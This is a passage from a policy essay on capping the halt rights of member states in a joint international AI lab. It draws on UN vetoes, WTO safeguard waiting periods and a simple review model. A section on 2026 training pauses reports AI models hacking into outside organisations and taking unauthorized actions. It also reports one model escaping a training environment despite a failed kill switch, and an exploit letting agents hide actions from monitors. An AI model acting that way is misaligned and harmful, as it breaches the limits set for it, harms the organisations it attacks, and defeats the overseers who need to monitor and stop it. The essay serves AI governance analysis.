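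The arguments for and against a cap therefore have to come from what states have said about other limits. In 1945 the sponsoring powers said they could not be expected to take on duties as serious as keeping the peace because of a decision they had opposed. On that view, a state cannot predict when its vital interests will be at stake, and a great power that had used its last veto in March could face sanctions or even military action in June. The other members might also try to use up its vetoes. The US blocked Vietnam's application to join the UN six times in a row. Under a cap of two, Vietnam's supporters could have submitted it a third time, when the US had no vetoes left.

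Many reformers would also find a cap on the number of vetoes irrelevant. They object mainly to vetoes that shield mass killing, and a state that cast one such veto a year would stay within any plausible cap. This may be why they propose limiting the veto for particular kinds of decision. A cap would, however, avoid the need to agree on what counts as a vital interest. Permanent members have long accepted in principle that they should use the veto only for vital matters, but the Charter doesn't say what those are. With two vetoes a year, each state would have to decide for itself.

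The 2024 record gives a rough idea of how much a veto cap would change. Of the seven failed drafts, Russia and China jointly vetoed one, and Russia and the US each vetoed three alone. Under a limit of two vetoes each, Russia could have left China to veto the draft they both opposed and blocked two of its other three, and the US could have blocked two of its three. At most two of the seven drafts would have passed, and the vetoing states would have chosen which, assuming they could foresee the year's drafts.

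A cap on vetoes would first eliminate joint vetoes. One veto is enough to defeat a draft, so 56 of the 320 vetoes cast up to 2025 were redundant. Allies would have a reason to take turns vetoing, as two lab members might take turns halting the lab.

Any binding cap would also need the agreement of the states it restrained. Article 108 of the Charter requires two-thirds of UN members to ratify an amendment, including all five permanent members, and the US and Russia have repeatedly said they will accept no limit on the veto. A US senator made the same point at the founding conference in 1945 by tearing up his copy of the draft Charter in front of delegates who opposed the veto. A permanent member could promise on its own to stay below some number, but it could later withdraw the promise. The founders of a joint lab could agree on a cap more easily, because nobody yet holds a halt right. If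 they left the cap for later and treaty changes needed every member's approval, any member could block it.

### Trade safeguards and the waiting period

Trade negotiators did agree to limit repeated use. Under the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards, in force since 1995, a government may restrict imports of a product if a surge in them causes or threatens serious injury to its own producers. It must investigate first, but it doesn't need the other members' consent or have to show that the exporters did anything wrong.

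A safeguard can last up to four years, or eight with an extension. Article 7.5 then bars the government from applying another to the same product for as long as the last one was in force, or for two years if that is longer.

| Length of the safeguard | Wait before another on the same product |
|---|---|
| 180 days or less | One year from the start of the last one, if the government has used no more than two in the past five years |
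| One year | Two years |
| Four years | Four years |
| Eight years | Eight years |

Developing countries may keep a safeguard for up to ten years. Before applying it again, they need to wait only half as long as it lasted, though still at least two years. The rule for short measures comes close to a veto budget, since it requires a gap between uses and limits the number of uses over a fixed period.

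The wait matters more because the other penalties are weak at first. Countries whose exports suffer may retaliate with their own barriers, but they must hold off for three years if imports have risen in absolute terms and the government has followed the rules.

Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, explain why governments might want such a limit. Governments agree to cut tariffs before they know how hard their own industries will press for protection. Later, each government knows how much pressure it faces, but its trading partners don't. If a government could raise a tariff whenever it claimed to be under severe pressure, it would make the claim constantly, and the agreement would do little to limit tariffs. If using the exception today rules it out for some time, a government under mild pressure does better to wait. Its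 partners can then infer from its use of the exception that the pressure is high, without requiring proof.

As in the four-review model, governments save the exception for later, but only if they care enough about the future, and they save it for times of political need. Bagwell and Staiger count this as success, because the exception exists to relieve political pressure that might otherwise break the agreement. A halt right, by contrast, would exist to stop dangerous work. A waiting period would therefore fail the lab if it led members to save their halts for the moments of greatest pressure at home, even though it would be working as the model predicts.

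The four-review model can also show how a waiting period compares with a yearly cap. Suppose a member may halt whenever it likes, but must then let a set number of reviews pass before halting again. The member does not discount the future, and the others still lose 0.5 from each halt.

| Rule | Lowest danger worth a halt | Halts a year | Net gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait one review | 0.268 | 1.69 | 0.226 |
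| Wait two reviews | 0.382 | 1.11 | 0.211 |
| Wait three reviews | 0.451 | 0.83 | 0.187 |
| Cap of two a year | 0 to 0.625, depending on the date and halts left | 2 | 0.320 |

A waiting period does worse than a cap of two because it leaves the lab unprotected straight after each halt, even if the next danger is grave. It also gives a member less reason to hold back, because a member that has gone a year without halting has no more halts available than one whose wait has just ended. An impatient member would hold back even less. If it valued each review half as much as the one before, as a government facing an election might, a one-review wait would lead it to halt over any danger above 0.172. But a waiting period does prevent a member from halting the lab twice in a row, and it avoids the rush to use up leftover halts in October.

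### What governments do when a safeguard is unavailable

More than 160 WTO members have accepted these limits, so states will sometimes agree to a waiting period on a power they use alone. They may have agreed partly because every government wants the exception for its own imports but suffers when other countries use it against its exports. A member of a joint lab would be in a similar position. But trading states also had other ways to protect their industries, which made the limits easier to accept.

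The main alternative to a safeguard is an antidumping duty, an extra tariff on goods that foreign firms sell abroad for less than at home. A government needs to show only "material" injury, a lower standard than for a safeguard. It can target particular countries, owes them no compensation, and can renew the duties every five years without a waiting period. By the WTO's counts, members imposed roughly 4,000 antidumping measures between 1995 and 2020 and about 200 safeguards. The waiting period for safeguards can't explain this gap alone, because antidumping duties are also easier to use in other ways. We also can't tell from the counts whether governments saved their safeguards for times of high pressure.

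There is better evidence that governments replace one trade barrier with another. Bown and Tovar (2011), in *Trade Liberalization, Antidumping, and Safeguards*, found that after India cut its tariffs sharply in the 1990s, the products with the largest cuts were more likely to receive antidumping duties or safeguards. The negotiators of the safeguards agreement knew that governments made such substitutions. In 1981, after a US agency had refused safeguard protection for American carmakers, Japan agreed under US pressure to limit its car exports. The safeguards agreement later banned such deals but left antidumping duties in place.

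A government can escape the limits on safeguard tariffs by giving a different reason for them, as the US did with steel. In March 2002 it imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30% on steel, meant to last three years. It dropped them in December 2003, after a WTO ruling against them and a European threat to retaliate. In 2018 it taxed steel imports again, at 25%, but on grounds of national security, which involved no time limit or waiting period. The EU and others called the tariffs safeguards in disguise. WTO panels rejected the security justification in 2022, but in 2023 other panels held that the tariffs weren't safeguards either, because the US had not imposed them as such. The US kept the tariffs and raised them to 50% in 2025.

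The EU's response to those tariffs is the clearest example of a time limit's effects. In July 2018 it introduced its own steel safeguard, fearing that steel shut out of the US would flood Europe. The EU extended the measure to June 2026, the end of the eight years that the WTO allows. Article 7.5 would then have required it to wait another eight years before imposing a new steel safeguard. In October 2025 the European Commission proposed a replacement outside the safeguards agreement, which would cut the tariff-free quota by 47% and double the duty on imports above it to 50%. The limit ended the safeguard on time, but the proposed replacement was stricter and had no eight-year limit. Lab members that had run out of halts would likewise have reason to look for other ways to delay the work.

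## Designing a veto budget for a joint AI lab

A member of a joint lab would often have two reasons to call a halt at the same review, a danger and its own gain from the delay. The example below gives each reason a number at each of the year's four reviews, and the member knows all the numbers in January. The member also loses 0.5 from each halt, through delayed work and lost goodwill, so it calls one only if the two numbers for that review add up to more than 0.5.

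| Review | Danger | Gain from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| April | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| July | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| October | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Without a cap, the member halts the lab in April, July and October. With a cap of two halts, it gives up the one in April. With a cap of one, it halts only in July, when the danger is the lowest of the year. The danger it stops over the year falls from 1.5 with no cap to 0.9 with a cap of two and 0.2 with a cap of one. The cap reduces the number of halts but raises the share that the member calls for its own advantage, from a third with no cap to half with two halts and all with one.

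This depends on the size of the strategic gain. If the July delay were worth less than 0.6 to the member, October would have the highest total, and the member would use its single halt to stop the worst danger. A cap removes the halts that matter least to the member, whatever its reasons for calling them.

Members can also foresee strategic gains more easily than dangers, because elections, share sales and contract awards have dates. Suppose that in the four-review model, where a member learns of each danger only at the review and loses nothing by halting, a delay in July is always worth an extra 0.5 to the member. A halt saved for July is then worth 1 on average, so a member with one halt should let every danger in January and April pass, even the worst possible one. The danger it stops averages 0.5, the same as if it had picked a review at random, compared with 0.742 if July offered no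 strategic gain. A member with two halts would save one for July and use the other on a danger at one of the remaining three reviews.

A cap still protects the other partners when one member has many chances to gain strategically from a halt. A member that stood to gain at every review could stop the lab four times a year without a cap, but only once with a cap of one. The cap also blocks some halts that the same member would call for safety, and how much this matters depends on how often the lab needs to stop.

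### Four training pauses in five months

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training twice between July and November 2026. OpenAI first paused because its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and because there was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on models it meant to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The largest run did not restart until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

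TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's first pause came after its models broke into three organisations during security tests. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some was still waiting for a manual review.

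The company has since delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No specific incident prompted the delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company's filing for its stock market listing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month to guard against theft of the model weights (NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*). This appears to be the same delay.

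Suppose a member had needed one halt for each of these pauses, in a budget year starting on 1 July. At a lab like OpenAI, a budget of one halt would have run out by August and a budget of two on 20 September, with more than nine months of the year left. At a lab like Anthropic, the member would have used its second halt in November. The Forethought plan would let the project hire more than one company, and if it had hired both of these, the member would have needed two halts by the end of August. If each halt lasted 14 days, Anthropic's six-week delay alone would have required three halts.

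OpenAI also stopped research workloads in which its models could run code or use the internet. On 28 September it halted the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Counting these decisions as halts would use up a veto budget even sooner.

The count is a rough guide to how often a member would need a halt. It includes pauses the companies made on their own, whereas a member would need its halt only if the managers refused to stop. But it leaves out any danger the managers ignored. It also begins in the month of a serious incident, which probably makes the year look busier than usual, and two of the four pauses resulted from break-ins of the same kind.

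Outsiders can't check the dates either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see it begin. The post accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, and they rose about 7% that morning, though index funds also had to buy them at the time. If observers can't agree on whether a company delayed its own work for safety or for publicity, states would find it even harder to agree on why a rival called a halt.

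### What nine budgets add up to

A single member could run out of halts within weeks while the members together had enough to close the lab for a year. If nine members each had two 30-day halts, they could stop work for 540 days by using them one after another. Seven members could stop work for a year, since their 14 halts cover 420 days, but six could stop it for only 360 days.

The treaty could prevent this by making halts over the same danger run at the same time. It could also guarantee a period of work after each halt. With 30 days of work after every 30-day halt, the members could stop the lab for only about half the year. But the guarantee would leave the lab unprotected during each of those work periods, as a waiting period does.

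A third option is a ceiling on the total, such as 90 days a year for all members combined. This would favour the largest funders, who lose most from delay. Three 30-day halts would use up the ceiling, so a member that expected a strategic window in the autumn would have to halt before its partners used up the days. A member that saw a real danger in December might have no days left. Forethought sees great value in being able to stop work for several months while AI is improving very fast, so the ceiling would have to leave the lab free to pause for longer by a vote.

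### Halts or days, and over what period

Instead of two 14-day halts, a member could have 28 days to divide as it liked. This would suit a member with good experts, which could stop the lab for three days to check a test result and then let work resume. The pauses of 2026 ranged from eleven days to at least six weeks, so a fixed length would have fitted few of them. But a budget in days would allow more short strategic halts. If three days were enough to spoil a rival's announcement, a member could do it nine times with 28 days but only twice with two halts. Counting each halt as at least seven days would limit the member to four halts.

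A longer budget period helps a member save its halts for the worst dangers. In the four-review model, an average of two halts a year yields a net annual gain of 0.250 if the budget is one halt every six months, 0.320 if it is two every year, and 0.378 if it is four every two years. But a member with four halts could use them all in the first year, stopping the lab at every review and leaving none for the second. An outgoing government could also use up its successor's halts. Shorter periods therefore favour the other members, who want steady work and a quick end to any one member's obstruction.

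Letting members carry over unused halts gives some of the benefit of a longer budget period and reduces the pressure to use them up. It mainly rewards members that seldom halt the lab. The treaty would need to limit carryover, because if all nine members entered a year with two 30-day halts and one saved from the year before, the total halt time available would rise from 540 days to 810.

### Refunds and charges

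A baseball team keeps its challenge if the camera shows it was right. A lab that returned justified halts would need a vote or a panel of experts to decide which ones qualified. A vote would favour members with many allies, and if it followed the weighted voting in Forethought's plan, the US could block the return of any halt. A panel would favour members with the staff to document a danger. The lab might instead return a halt whenever it had to change the model afterwards, but its managers would then have a reason to leave a flaw unfixed to avoid returning the halt.

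Even a perfect judge would only partly solve the problem. Suppose the member in the opening example has one halt and gets it back if the danger proves to be above 0.5. It halts in April over a danger of 0.6, gets the halt back and uses it in July for its own advantage. In October, when the danger is 0.7, it has none left. The refund allows the worthwhile halt in April but doesn't prevent the strategic one in July.

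The members could also replace the cap with a rising price. A member's first halt each year would be free, and for each further halt it would give the other members money or computing time. This would partly compensate them for the delay, which a cap does not do. The table applies this to a member in the four-review model that cares only about danger and whose halts each cause the others a loss of 0.5.

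| Rule | Net gain a year |
|---|---|
| Cap of two | 0.320 |
| One free halt, then a charge of 0.25 each | 0.372 |
| One free halt, then a charge of 0.50 each | 0.487 |
| One free halt, then a charge of 0.75 each | 0.410 |

A charge equal to the harm comes close to the ideal rule's 0.500. A charge 50% lower or higher still does better than the best cap. This tolerance matters because nobody knows what a halt would cost. OpenAI said that its security changes in August came at great cost but gave no total. Experts cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said the computing needed to investigate the July hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which leaves out the value of the lost time. Anthropic warned in its filing that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

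Charges favour rich members, since the US could easily pay a sum that would deter New Zealand. Scaling the charge to each member's share of the project would reduce this advantage but would not change the motive for halting. In the opening example, the member would use its free halt in July and then refuse to pay 0.5 for another in October, because stopping the year's greatest danger would be worth only 0.3 to it after its own losses.

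### Halts that need no budget

The cap on halts could apply only to members acting alone. Under the Forethought plan, any four of the nine founders can already block a deployment. The treaty could also let any four of them halt training without using up any of their individual halts. Members that all saw a danger would then have less reason to wait for another member to use one of its own.

Suppose each of the other eight founders recognises a real danger half the time and backs a pretext one time in ten, and that they judge independently. A member that needed three co-signers would find them for 86% of real dangers and 4% of pretexts. With two co-signers, the figures would be 96% and 19%. Real governments would not judge independently. Founders that share intelligence may be misled by the same errors, and all eight might have an interest in slowing the US. They could also trade signatures.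 A co-signing rule favours members with many allies, and the US would probably resist it, because four allies could stop the project as often as they liked.

A failed safety test could also stop the work automatically. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes this for private developers. Each time a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and other developers pause related work. They resume only when the model meets safety thresholds. At a joint lab, such a rule would protect members without strong technical teams, which could rely on the tests instead of their own judgement. The rule would not cover dangers nobody had thought to test for, and members would argue over what the tests should include.

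OpenAI already applies a similar rule to individual activities. Help Net Security reports that if the company's monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A joint lab's staff would need the same freedom to pause work. Rationing these pauses would be dangerous, and they are too short to be of much strategic use.

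Built-in waiting times would further reduce the need for halts. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Members of a joint lab could study the model during the wait before deciding whether to spend a halt. No member would choose the date, so none could time the wait to hurt a rival. But the wait would delay research after every new model, including harmless ones.

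### Judging the motive or removing the gain

Under a motive test like Batson's, the partners would point to something suspicious, such as a halt in the week before a share sale, and a panel would decide whether the member's safety reason was genuine. Members that depended on the lab's progress and had few opportunities to use a halt strategically would gain most. A member whose experts distrusted a model but couldn't yet prove a fault would lose.

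The pattern of halts would rarely show whether a member was honest, since even three halts in strategic windows can leave a one in three chance that it was. Members could collect better evidence if every delegation filed a sealed rating of the danger at each review, whether or not it called a halt. With four reviews a year, the partners would have four ratings from each member to examine instead of one or two halts. They would have grounds to suspect a member whose ratings were higher than everyone else's only in its own strategic windows. A dishonest member could inflate its other ratings as well, but its partners would then take all of them less seriously.

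Any penalty should apply to the member's next halt, because a panel might not rule until the current one had ended. Trade panels took four years to reject the security justification for US steel tariffs, and a halt would be over in weeks. Errors would also do less harm, since a panel that wrongly took away a member's next halt would leave its partners' halts in place, whereas wrongly lifting a current halt could let a dangerous run continue.

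Making delay less profitable may be easier than judging motives. The lab could set the price of each share sale in advance, and judge bids for a contract on work completed before any halt. If a halt always ran for its full length unless the lab's safety staff published a reason to end it, a government could not offer to end it early in exchange for a concession on tariffs. In the opening example, cutting the July gain from 0.9 to below 0.6 would move the single halt to October. The lab has no control over elections or rivals' announcements, so members could still time some halts for strategic gain.

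### Ways around the budget

Managers, or a member allied with them, could use a decoy plan to provoke another member into using up its halts. A member with one halt should let moderate dangers pass early in the year, so the decoy would have to look grave. The halt would also delay the lab's work, but whoever set up the decoy might accept that to avoid being halted later in the year. The trick would be harder if reviews followed a fixed schedule and each member got an extra halt whenever the managers added reviews. Returning the halt if the managers withdrew the plan that provoked it would also help.

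Members might also use up their halts before they expire. In the four-review model, a member that starts with two halts has an even chance of using one in October, so nine such members would call four or five on average that month. At 30 days each, these would stop the lab for about 135 days if they ran one after another, but only 30 if they ran at the same time. Starting each member's budget year in a different month would also keep the unused halts from all expiring together, although each member would still have its own deadline.

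Allied members could take turns halting the lab, each citing a slightly different danger. Allowing only one halt per flaw in a given model would help, but someone would have to decide whether two flaws were the same. Guaranteeing a period of work between halts is a more reliable defence because it requires no such judgement.

A member with no halts left could still obstruct the lab by asking for more safety tests, paying its contribution late or refusing visas to staff. Some members could do much more. Forethought suggests that the countries essential to the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines to get the US to join the project. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could still make that threat after joining, and the US would have half the data centres on its soil. A cap on halts therefore weakens members like New Zealand most, because they would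 have neither advantage and the halt is their only real power.

The managers might also fail to stop, or only pretend to. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed during the September escape. In October, according to The Straits Times, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found an exploit AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. Members would need to test the switches regularly and monitor the data centres' power use themselves. Otherwise, a member could use one of its two halts on a stop that never took effect and have only one left.

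### A danger that arrives after the last halt

The most serious objection to any cap is that a grave danger may arrive when a member has no halts left. In the four-review model, 41% of dangers above 0.9 arrive after a member with one halt a year has already used it. With two halts the figure is 17%, and with three it is 5%. These percentages assume that the member has no strategic window to save a halt for and that dangers are independent, though the pauses of 2026 suggest that dangers come in clusters.

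How much the objection matters depends partly on how harmful delay is, and people in the field disagree about that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower development but considers a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. His group, the AI Futures Project, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If Amodei is right, a needless halt wastes a lead that the lab may need later. If Lifland is right, a month's delay may do little harm or even some good, and the case for capping vetoes largely disappears.

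Defenders of a cap can reply that governments may not agree to an unlimited halt right. The US would pay for about half the project, and it could build advanced AI alone if eight partners could each stop the joint lab at will. The realistic choice may then be between a limited halt right and none. In the four-review model, two halts a year do more good than no halt right. Nobody has asked governments what they would accept, so this reply depends on a guess about negotiations.

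A member with no halts left would still have some protection. Failed tests and staff alerts would stop work without using anyone's budget, and the member could also halt work if three other founders joined. These routes would help least when only one member believed in the danger, which is when the right to halt alone matters most, because four worried founders could halt work together.

The treaty could cover that case with an overdraft, which would let a member with no halts left call one more and give up two from the following years. In the opening example, the member could then stop the October danger after spending its halt in July. But a member could also use the overdraft for a strategic window, and a state that expected the decisive period of AI development to end within a year would lose little by giving up later halts. The lab could reduce this abuse by ending an overdrawn halt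 after three days unless the other members examined the evidence and voted to extend it. If the member was right about the danger but the others voted against it, the lab would go ahead with the dangerous work.
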